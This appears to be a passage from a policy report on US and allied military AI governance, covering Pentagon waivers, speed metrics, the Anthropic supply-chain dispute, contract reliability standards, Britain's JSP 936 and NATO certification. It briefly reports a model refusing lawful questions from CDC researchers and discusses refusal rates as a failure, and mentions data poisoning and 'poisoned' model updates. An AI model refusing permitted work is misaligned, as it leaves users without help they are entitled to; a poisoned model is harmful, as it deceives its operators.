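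The main legal critique of the strategy is *Military AI Policy by Contract*, by Jessica Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University. She objects that the strategy treats governance requirements as barriers to deployment, so rules that used to apply by default become exceptions that somebody has to defend. In *Professor*, an article for the trade publication WashingtonExec, Kirkland (2026) reports her more specific objection that the strategy does not mention compensating controls, which are substitute safeguards that an official might demand in return for a waiver. For example, the board could excuse a drone from cold-weather trials on condition that nobody flies it below freezing. The strategy permits the board to set such a condition but does not require it.

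This objection is hard to answer, and it doesn't depend on the old rules having been good. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) say that many of the barriers were long overdue for removal, but that the Pentagon hasn't built the staff, policy and test facilities to replace them. Retirements, buyouts and layoffs are also shrinking the purchasing staff who would have to judge what a project can safely do without.

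### Measuring speed

Hegseth set seven "pace-setting projects", including Agent Network and GenAI.mil, and told the central AI office to measure how fast each one deploys and how long its operating cycles take. The office reports the results monthly to the deputy secretary and the under secretary. It also ranks a larger group of projects by "speed and impact" and measures how much people use each system and how it affects missions. Future funding depends mainly on these two measures. Even military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review.

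The strategy sets no measure of accidents, wrong answers or near misses. Officials could count errors under "mission impact" or leave them out. Usage is a particularly poor guide to safety, because people who trust a tool too much will use it more. A team that spends two extra months halving its target classifier's error rate will look worse on speed and perhaps no better on anything else in the monthly report.

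Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. Thirty days is enough for some useful tests of one model on one task. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 trials without a dangerous answer to show that a model gives one less than once in 1,000 questions. If an expert takes an hour to judge each answer, about 17 experts could finish in a month. But several suppliers release models every few months, and staff use them for thousands of tasks. Tests of tired operators over full shifts, or of agents that change as they work, would take longer.

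Kane and Chaudhry argue against the deadline on grounds of reliability. If nobody has found out how a model fails, operators learn not to trust it and work around it, so hurried testing may slow adoption in the end. That is plausible for failures operators can see, but they may keep using a model whose failures they can't see. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warned before the strategy appeared that the evaluation of such models for national security was heading for a race to the bottom. The law firm Holland & Knight, in its advice to contractors, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), expects less time for testing and authorisation but no relaxation of strict cyber-security standards.

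### Did the strategy remove human judgement?

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that the strategy "apparently removed" the requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The public text doesn't support this. Hegseth doesn't mention human judgement or Directive 3000.09, which contains the requirement, and he doesn't name any policy that he is repealing. The White House's June order to update the directive implies that it was still in force. However, the strategy has a classified annex, whose contents are unknown.

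Human Rights Watch has a better case about where the policy is heading. Hegseth's order to align AI guidance with his strategy gives officials a reason to press for a weaker directive. The board might also waive the requirement for a particular weapon, because no statute imposes it. Either step would need a further decision, and there is no public evidence that anyone has made one.

### What has happened since

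There appears to be no public record of the board granting a specific waiver. The strategy does not require the board to publish its decisions, so it may have granted dozens or none. Kane and Chaudhry credit the Pentagon with removing many non-statutory barriers over 18 months, but they name no waiver, and much of that period came before the board existed.

The department has not always been fast, either. Kane and Chaudhry report that it missed its July deadline for the pace-setting projects' first demonstrations and, as of August, had said nothing about the projects' status. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that Grok and ChatGPT arrived on GenAI.mil on 31 August, more than seven months after the strategy. The delay might reflect careful security checks or ordinary contract problems. The department widened access to its most highly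 classified networks sooner. According to Kane and Chaudhry, on 1 May it raised the number of companies cleared to supply frontier models to those networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluators.

AI has also sped up combat. In the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Hegseth's strategy does not explain all of this, because Tillipman describes the arrangements for using Claude as already in place when he issued it. The published totals don't include how many officers checked the targets or how long they spent on each one, so readers can't judge from them how careful the checks were.

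## Can a defence ministry set standards for commercial AI?

The Pentagon buys its frontier models from companies that built them mainly for other customers. Industry produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024, according to Stanford figures in GAO's April 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*. Unlike a submarine builder, an AI company that dislikes the Pentagon's conditions can decline the sale and still have plenty of buyers.

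### What a buyer can demand

A contract term works only if someone can tell whether the supplier has met it. The Pentagon first funded Project Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability quickly. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told GAO that they then couldn't hold vendors to their weekly deliverables, and they are now adding performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts. Adding terms after signing is much harder. FEMA, the civilian disaster agency, used an existing contract to meet a deadline and then couldn't make the vendor test its planning software.

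A buyer can also ask for a copy of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. If the military runs that copy on its own network, it can keep using the version it tested. The Pentagon had something close to this with Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security users. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), once Anthropic had handed a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it couldn't alter it, shut it down or see what users typed. A frozen copy prevents unannounced changes, but it doesn't show what data the company used for training, which the Air Force has struggled to learn from its suppliers.

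Buyers need test data that the supplier has never seen. Suppose the Navy has 1,000 sonar recordings for testing, and 400 of them leak into a model's training data. The model gets all 400 right and 90 per cent of the other 600. It scores 94 per cent, so the Navy expects six errors in every hundred new recordings but gets ten. In guidance from April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to keep test data from vendors and to make it as similar as possible to the data the system will process in use.

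A buyer uses an acceptance test to decide whether to take delivery. The test needs a pass mark, experts to judge the results, and a buyer who is willing to refuse the product. Maven's managers gave small contracts to several vendors and tried their products before committing to larger purchases. Comparing products this way makes it easier to choose without a perfect pass mark, although the best one may still be too weak. The managers had no standard test to use, and officials at NIST, the federal standards institute, told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI don't exist yet.

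Security certification needs an agreed list of controls and an inspector who can withhold approval. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top secret work. That process checks whether outsiders could read or tamper with sensitive material, so a model from a cleared company could still mistake a hospital for a barracks.

Finally, a buyer can exclude a supplier if it has the legal authority and a substitute. The Army rejected a proposal to license targeting software for its XM-30 combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet, and is looking for cheaper terms. A headquarters that depends on one model during a war can't drop its supplier as easily.

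### How much is the Pentagon's business worth?

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. They were "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most federal purchasing rules. Companies like the flexibility, but GAO has found that such agreements risk being less accountable and transparent than ordinary contracts.

Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, so it was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that the company's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The Pentagon's share of that is

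$100 million ÷ $65 billion ≈ 0.15 per cent

At that rate Anthropic takes in $100 million about every 13 and a half hours. Estimates for OpenAI, which held another of the agreements, vary more. In August 2026 The Business Times reported a figure of over $40 billion, and in late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it at about $70 billion. All of these are run rates, which scale up recent sales to a full year, so they are less reliable than audited accounts.

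| Revenue estimate | Share if the ceiling is spread over two years | Share if the Pentagon spends it all in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, $65 billion | 0.15% | 0.31% |
| OpenAI, $70 billion | 0.14% | 0.29% |
| OpenAI, $40 billion | 0.25% | 0.50% |

The ceilings may overstate what the Pentagon spent, because it does not have to spend the full amount. They also leave out sales through other contractors, some of which build Claude into their own products. But even if Anthropic's defence business were ten times the ceiling, it would come to about 1.5 per cent of revenue. On money alone, the Pentagon's position is similar to its position with the Orange Book, when it was too small a customer to redirect the computer industry.

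A defence ministry has leverage over companies beyond the money it spends. A bank may take the Pentagon's approval as a sign that a product is secure, though nobody seems to have measured how much that approval is worth. Classified work also gives a company access to problems and users it can't find elsewhere, and a company that waited 18 months for a clearance has a strong reason to keep it.

The government's legal powers probably matter most, because they can affect an AI company's sales to other customers. Suppose an aircraft manufacturer pays an AI company $50 million a year and uses a tenth of the service on defence contracts. A Pentagon ban on using the AI in defence work would cost the AI company $5 million a year, while an order to the manufacturer to stop all business with the company would cost it the full $50 million. Hegseth attempted the wider ban against Anthropic in February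 2026.

### The Anthropic dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed uses including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

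In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. By the company's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats were inconsistent because they treated the company as both a danger to national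 security and essential to it, and the court later held this against the government.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave those already relying on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

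OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. It reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. He had just lost the business to a rival, so his remark is weak evidence about whether the layer works. If the layer can block requests, it may restrict the Pentagon more directly than Anthropic's clauses did.

The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic on 3 March under two statutes. A day later the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote that "we are very close here". No deal followed, and Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts.

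| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, a 2010 law on sabotage of military computer systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Preliminary decision | For Anthropic, 26 March | Refused to block the designation |
| Main decision | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by two votes to one |
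| Must the supplier be hostile? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because negotiations had failed |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had changed its reasons. Michael first warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. The government later dropped this claim and argued only that the company might supply a "poisoned" new version. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, so the widest form of the Pentagon's leverage was unlawful.

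Lin found that Michael had written the risk assessment that Pentagon rules require from the under secretary for intelligence. He wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. This also matters for safety, because SUBSAFE's separate offices are meant to prevent this kind of conflict of interest.

The appeals court took a broader view of risk. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account of the ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The researchers were using the ordinary commercial version of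 Claude, not Claude Gov. The judges accepted as reasonable the Pentagon's fear that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during operations. The dissenting judge thought that this statute, too, required malicious intent.

The two rulings can stand together because they concern different laws. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the second designation as still in force. In October a spokesperson said the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably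 grant it. There has been no public report of a settlement.

Anthropic kept both limits after the Pentagon banned it, and its reported revenue passed $65 billion five months later. The Pentagon had more success with other companies, and by May it had cleared eight for its most classified networks. It still took about eight months to stop using Claude, two more than Trump had allowed. The delay suggests that the Pentagon depended somewhat on the model, although the litigation may also have slowed the change.

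### Who should decide what a model is safe for?

Amodei based his case on Anthropic's experience of training and testing Claude. The company believed that the model couldn't yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. He told Michael that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". He accepted that the Pentagon, not a company, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. On surveillance, he argued instead that AI allows things existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough.

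The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the officials they appoint must control lawful military action. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to go beyond a limit. An officer with a missile two minutes away can't wait for a company's permission. Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He argues that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses.

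The Pentagon also said that it didn't want to do what Anthropic feared. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes its spokesman Sean Parnell as saying in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". But "human involvement" can mean very little, since Directive 3000.09 doesn't always require a person to approve the individual target. The Pentagon could truthfully say that a human was involved even if Claude chose the target, which Anthropic could object to.

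The Pentagon's argument about authority is strong, because a commander shouldn't need a supplier's consent in the middle of a battle and voters can't remove the supplier's chief executive. But authority doesn't make a model accurate. A site manager who lifts eight tonnes with a crane that its manufacturer rates for five is taking a foolish risk, even if no law forbids it.

The comparison with a crane only partly favours Anthropic, because an outside engineer can check a crane's rating, while the company's judgement of Claude rested largely on its own work. Anthropic also had a public reputation for caution to protect. System safety divides the job better, because engineers provide the evidence and an official uses it to decide whether to accept the risk. An "any lawful use" clause leaves that decision with the official but doesn't require the supplier to hand over the evidence.

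### Limits on use and standards of reliability

A limit on use, such as "Claude may not choose targets", forbids a task no matter how well the model performs it. A standard of reliability, such as "Claude may not choose targets until it picks a civilian vehicle less than once in 10,000 decisions", permits the task once the model meets the standard, which only testing can show.

Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare mostly because of reliability. Amodei wrote that some uses were beyond what "today's technology can safely and reliably do", so a better model with better evidence of its reliability might satisfy him. Reliability was only part of the objection to surveillance. Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but a more accurate model would also make mass surveillance more effective, so better test results could not resolve the whole objection.

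A contract could permit "any lawful use" of a model and still require it to pass a demanding test. Before the Pentagon approved each new version of Claude, it and its cloud providers gave the model prompts resembling real tasks and compared the answers with baselines and human responses. The court described this testing without mentioning a pass mark, and its account of the negotiations is about permitted uses, not error rates.

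Some of the appeal judges also seemed worried about reliability. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both remarks apply to every frontier model, so they are a better argument for testing all suppliers than for excluding one.

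A standard would also have to separate refusals from mistakes. Suppose one model refuses two lawful requests in a hundred and gets one wrong, while another refuses none and gets three wrong. The first may suit a targeting staff that has time to ask a person when the model refuses, while the second may be better for a medic who needs some answer at once. If a contract specifies only a "reliable" model, the supplier can't tell which one to deliver, so the contract needs to state an acceptable rate for each kind of failure.

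### Attempts at common tests and terms

MYSTIC DEPOT is the most promising attempt at a common test. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an "evaluation harness", software that can run the same tests on any supplier's model and score the results. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'*, the harness should work on classified and isolated networks, run automated attacks, and simulate poor communications. The agencies also wanted benchmarks for government work that would be hard for suppliers to game.

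MYSTIC DEPOT sets no measurable safety threshold. The harness would assess models against "government-defined criteria", which the government still has to define. If testing showed that a model misreads 3 per cent of intelligence reports, an official would have to decide whether that is a failure. One requested feature, a comparison of people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together, could help with that decision. If analysts alone miss eight missile launchers in a hundred and analysts with the model miss ten, the Pentagon has good reason to reject the model for that task without agreeing on an ideal miss rate.

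Section 1513 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a framework for the physical and cyber security of AI systems and then apply it to contractors through its purchasing rules or similar action, as Basumallik and colleagues explain. The framework has to cover insider threats, tampering by adversaries, and data poisoning, which is the deliberate corruption of the data a model learns from. These threats partly concern robustness, since a poisoned classifier might miss every vehicle with a certain marking. The Pentagon must also weigh the benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Its progress report to Congress was due by 16 June 2026.

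The section could lead to rules that an inspector can check, such as who may copy a model's weights. But neither it nor section 1533, which orders the common framework for assessing models, limits how often a model may fail. Basumallik and colleagues find the lack of performance thresholds in section 1533 understandable, because such numbers could soon be out of date. They also found a gap in its coverage, since the act requires assessments only of "major" systems, meaning those with at least 500 users a year in the department. That would include a chatbot for travel claims but not a targeting model with 40 users in one headquarters.

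The Pentagon's most extensive contract terms for AI cover a subject only loosely connected with accidents. In October 2026 it issued model contract clauses to carry out President Trump's order against "woke AI". MeriTalk reports that they require language models to be ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", which means putting factual accuracy first and admitting uncertainty. Suppliers may have to provide documents about the model and a way for users to report bad outputs. For riskier uses, officials can also ask about training, evaluations and safeguards. A supplier has 15 business days to respond to written notice of an apparent violation, and the department can treat a failure to correct the problem as a breach of a material term.

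The "unbiased AI" clauses don't contain a measurable safety threshold either, since the fifteen days is a deadline for a reply. If a model gave the wrong range for an enemy missile, an official could send a notice under the truth-seeking principle, but the published principles don't say how many such errors are too many. Pentagon components may also adapt the wording to each purchase. Still, the clauses give officials a way to demand information about a model, and the Pentagon could use the same procedure for dangerous errors if it added a limit.

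GAO's April audit examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, four of them at the Pentagon, and found that none of the agencies required staff to record what they had learned. At FEMA, officials noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage struggled to distinguish types of dwelling, and they expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training data. They told the vendor but didn't document the problem for other buyers. The audit recommended that agencies collect and share such lessons, including good contract clauses, and the Pentagon agreed. The audit was not meant to set a threshold and does not set one, but if Maven's staff found wording that held a vendor to an error rate, sharing it would let an Army office copy it.

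The Pentagon could write a safety threshold into its contracts without a new law. A clause might bar a model from targeting systems until government tests show that its rate of dangerous errors is below one in 1,000, and require every new version to pass the same tests. Some suppliers would refuse, because testing costs money and a published failure could hurt their other sales. But the White House wants the Pentagon to adopt the best models from several vendors quickly, and competition might lead at least one to accept. The Pentagon got "any lawful use" terms in much the same way, by insisting on them and turning to other companies when one refused.

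## What have other armed forces and alliances done?

In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) published a single set of AI rules for the whole department, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). Congress has told the Pentagon to produce something similar by June 2027. NATO promised a certification standard by the end of 2023 but has apparently not finished it. France and China have said little in public about how they test military AI.

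### What JSP 936 requires

The MOD's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is Part 1 of JSP 936 and contains the rules. In it, "must" marks a compulsory requirement, and "should" marks good practice that staff apply as far as possible. Part 2, which contains the guidance, isn't public.

The rules bind all MOD staff, from the first research on a system to its disposal. They cover software that recognises targets, planning aids for commanders, and a language model in a personnel department. They exclude public search engines, predictive text, and office assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot when the risk from their output is low. A language model that summarises intelligence for a targeting staff would therefore come under JSP 936 but seems to fall outside the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

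A team that can't meet a requirement may "tailor" it, provided the team assesses and manages the extra risk. The cover note calls the document an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. A British "must" is therefore not absolute, but a team that falls short still has to plan how it will comply.

Every use of AI gets an ethical risk rating, which combines the impact of a harm with its likelihood. The rating determines who must approve the project.

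| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The service or agency, which may delegate the decision |

Ethical risk includes physical injury, discrimination, psychological harm and unclear responsibility. The public part of JSP 936 doesn't define the five ratings, so an outsider can't tell whether a drone that attacks a bus once in 200 flights would go to a minister or to an investment committee.

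The rating also depends on residual risk, the risk left if the safeguards are "in place and working as intended". Suppose the drone picks a wrong vehicle once in 200 flights and the team expects its operator to abort nine in ten of those attacks. The team would rate the risk as one wrong attack in 2,000 flights. If tired operators abort only half, the real figure is one in 400, five times higher, and the official who approved the drone may have been too junior to do so. American officials accept residual risk too, but MIL-STD-882E requires the same depth of software analysis whether or not the drone has an abort button.

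JSP 936 requires teams to stop a system in some circumstances, a duty missing from the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets. If severe harm is occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, the team must halt development or use until it can manage the risk. It must also withdraw any system that behaves outside acceptable bounds, pending a review. But the British rule names no independent body that can order the halt, so a halt depends largely on whether the people running a project are willing to report that it has gone wrong.

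### The evidence a British team needs

Much of the evidence concerns the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. For the anti-tank drone, this might be open country in daylight, with winds below a certain speed. The team must do the following:

- define performance targets and show that the drone meets them, with more confidence where failure would be worse
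- test across the whole domain, including its boundaries and realistic unusual cases
- show that the drone behaves safely when it leaves the domain
- keep the data for training, testing and final verification separate
- test both old and new behaviour after an update
- monitor the drone's performance and its surroundings in service

If engineers retrained a drone to find netted tanks, the rule on updates would require a British team to check that the drone still recognised ordinary vehicles correctly. The American directive might not require a full retest in that case.

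The rules are weaker on how much testing is enough. A team must test the boundaries of the domain, but providing figures for how much of the domain its tests covered is only a "should". MOD also declined to set a scale of dependability and left the people who own each risk to judge whether the evidence is adequate.

Where AI replaces people or older equipment, a team may aim for performance that is "globally at least equivalent". This avoids the need to agree on an ideal error rate, but an average can hide a new danger. Suppose a mine-hunting crew misses 5 per cent of mines on any seabed, while an AI misses 1 per cent on sand and 20 per cent on rock. If four-fifths of the test area is sand, the AI misses 4.8 per cent overall and passes, although it misses four times as many mines on rock as the crew would. The requirement to test across the domain should reveal this if someone reports the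 results for rock separately.

MOD's policy requires "meaningful human control" through human involvement suited to the context. This is as open to interpretation as the American phrase about appropriate human judgement. MOD also refuses to list acceptable and unacceptable systems, because it says compliance depends on how a system does its work. That is sensible for a logistics tool, but for weapons it means the rules exclude no type in advance.

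Suppliers must meet the same level of confidence as the ministry's own engineers. They must explain why any third-party software they use doesn't undermine that confidence, and the ministry also requires a record of where all training and test data came from. Few frontier model developers disclose that much. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) adds that British evaluators' access to American laboratories' models depends on trust and goodwill. Britain can refuse to buy a model that lacks the required evidence, but it has little power to make an American company provide that evidence.

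### What the Responsible AI Senior Officers do

Each main body within the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who must ensure that all the body's AI projects have suitable assurance. If a unit wants to accept more ethical risk for a more effective weapon, the officer must see that someone identifies and manages the consequences. The officer must also be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy before the body uses it. Each body's executive board sends the second permanent under-secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence.

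MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025), the officers' report, is the first public account of these statements. By then, seventeen bodies had named an officer, including the Army, the Navy, the UK Hydrographic Office and Sheffield Forgemasters, a steel company. The job varies widely between them. At the SSRO, which regulates defence contracts awarded without competition, the officer advises on ethics and good practice while staff check what the AI has written. The Army's officer also has to consider weapons.

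The report calls the RAISO role "strategic and facilitative". RAISOs do not test or certify systems, and they aren't responsible for the assurance of any particular one. Project leaders manage most risks locally and pass the serious ones upwards. In the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, by contrast, an engineer with no responsibility for the schedule can stop a submarine's certification. JSP 936 recommends independent ethics assurance for large or ethically risky projects but does not require it.

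The report describes the whole effort as at a "formative stage". Over half of the bodies had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and most said they understood well where they were using AI. The main difficulty given in every statement was a shortage of qualified and experienced people. Several bodies also wanted more consistent contract terms, and staff were still working out what the general policy meant for particular systems. GAO found much the same problems at the Pentagon a year later.

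The British report is more candid than a press release, but the ministry is reporting on itself. The report doesn't include the statements or disclose how many AI systems the ministry has, how many received each risk rating, or whether anyone has used the halt rule. The ministry claims that its level of governance matches its AI activity, but gives no figures that would let readers check this. GAO, by contrast, could count the Pentagon's unfinished work because it had access to the records and did not answer to the Pentagon.

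No second officers' report appears to be public, although the statements are annual. There are other signs of progress. In 2026 the Defence AI Centre, which supports AI projects across the ministry, published a handbook that covers an AI system's life cycle. Burges Salmon, a law firm, thinks it indicates what evidence MOD will expect from suppliers. The centre also opened an AI Model Arena in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* (2026).

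Contracts are further behind. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) finds that they do not yet include JSP 936's duty to monitor AI in service. If a supplier has not agreed to share performance data, the ministry may be unable to do this monitoring. The brief also says that recent reforms have made British defence purchasing faster but not necessarily suited to AI.

Record-keeping is patchy too. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI output, according to its reply to a freedom of information request. JSP 936 requires documents produced with AI to be labelled as such. The exemption for low-risk office tools may cover many of these documents, so the reply doesn't prove a breach, but the ministry would struggle to detect one without central records.

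British ministers also want to adopt AI quickly. In June 2026 the Defence Secretary and other leaders wrote to all personnel about adopting it faster than the country's adversaries, in MOD's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). The same month, the head of the armed forces announced a Rapid AI Delivery Task Force. As far as is publicly known, Britain has not given any board the power to waive JSP 936 to speed adoption. A shortage of people is more likely to weaken its rules. The ministry's ethics advisory panel heard in May 2024 that "Responsible AI is not free", and MOD (2024) listed training, skills, technical assurance and international talks among the costs.

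### NATO's missing certificate

NATO's members have committed to six principles for AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Their defence ministers set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022 to help put these into practice. CADE's *NATO establishes review board to govern responsible use of AI* explains that each member names one person to the board. NATO describes the board as a forum for its members and the focal point of its work on responsible AI, but the board has no power to inspect a member's weapons.

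The board's main task was to write a certification standard, which it started on 7 February 2023. The standard was meant to be "user-friendly" and to let companies and institutions check new AI and data projects against international law and NATO's values. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) says that the standard would include quality controls and was due by the end of 2023.

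In November 2024 JSP 936 still described the standard as in development. Three years after the deadline, NATO does not appear to have published a finished version. It may have circulated one privately among its members, but that would help their armed forces only somewhat, and would not help a company that wanted to design a product to meet the standard.

A working certificate would be valuable. Suppose a Dutch radar uses AI to classify aircraft and passes the results to a British air-defence battery. The British crew must decide how far to trust a label from software it has never tested. With a common certificate, the crew would know the radar's error rate in fog or under jamming, and Britain wouldn't need to repeat the trials. A wrong label can kill allied aircrew, as happened in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

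It is difficult to turn six principles into pass marks that 32 governments accept. One member may want a limit on false alarms while another cares more about missed aircraft. Members must also agree on who does the testing and whether a company has to reveal its data to foreign inspectors. NATO hasn't said publicly that any of this caused the delay, but British, American and civilian bodies have all found it much easier to write principles than thresholds.

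### France and China

France created a defence AI agency, known by its French initials as AMIAD, in May 2024. It reports to the armed forces minister and has engineers near Rennes and researchers outside Paris. Its purpose is to give France its own military AI so that the country doesn't depend on foreign companies. Building its own models gives the agency an advantage over a buyer of finished products, because its engineers can inspect the training data and change a model after a failed test.

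The French government has said that it will not develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it accepts weapons with some autonomy under human command. Far less is public about how AMIAD decides that a model is good enough. There seems to be no French counterpart to the British officers' report, and no published error rate that a French system must meet. France may test its systems very thoroughly, but it has published little that other countries could copy.

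Even less is known about China, which keeps many of its national military standards secret, so outsiders can't say whether any of them sets a test for AI. China's 2021 position paper for the United Nations urges states to keep weapons under human control and to be cautious about military AI, but it doesn't describe what a Chinese testing range requires.

Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). He found that Chinese defence experts worried about technical obstacles to military AI and doubted how far commanders could trust it. These worries suggest that some Chinese specialists want better testing. They are poor evidence of how China's armed forces behave, since American experts had voiced similar worries for years before the Pentagon cut its operational testing office.

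It would therefore be a mistake to assume either that China skips safety tests or that it has solved problems that others have not. American officials who justify haste by saying that China faces fewer constraints are making a comparison that public sources do not support.

### The 2023 declaration

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. Among other commitments, states should put military AI through "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" for its defined uses and throughout its life. If a system keeps learning, they should make sure its critical safety features haven't degraded. They should also have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

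The shut-off commitment is harder to meet for some systems than for others. A headquarters can switch off a faulty planning tool in seconds. The anti-tank drone loses its radio link by design, so nobody can switch it off remotely, and it would have to detect its own error or stop when a timer ran out. The declaration gives deactivation only as an example of a safeguard, so a government could claim that either method was enough.

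By late November 2024 the State Department listed 58 states that had endorsed the declaration, including Britain and France but not China or Russia. Endorsing states publicly commit to the measures and meet to discuss how to carry them out. But the declaration isn't legally binding, and no inspector checks whether states comply. A government that endorsed it and did no testing would face no penalty beyond embarrassment if it were found out.

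It would be hard to do better with inspections. A foreign inspector would need to see a missile's software and test results to confirm that the software had passed, and these would also show how to fool the missile. Governments could still safely publish more than they do, such as the number of systems they have reviewed or withdrawn.

### The summit in A Coruña

The separate Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits have lost support among the largest powers. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a non-binding document with 20 principles. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, these included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. States would also share information about national oversight "where consistent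 with national security", which lets each state decide how much to reveal.

| Summit | States endorsing the final document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 on the day, later 45 | No | No |

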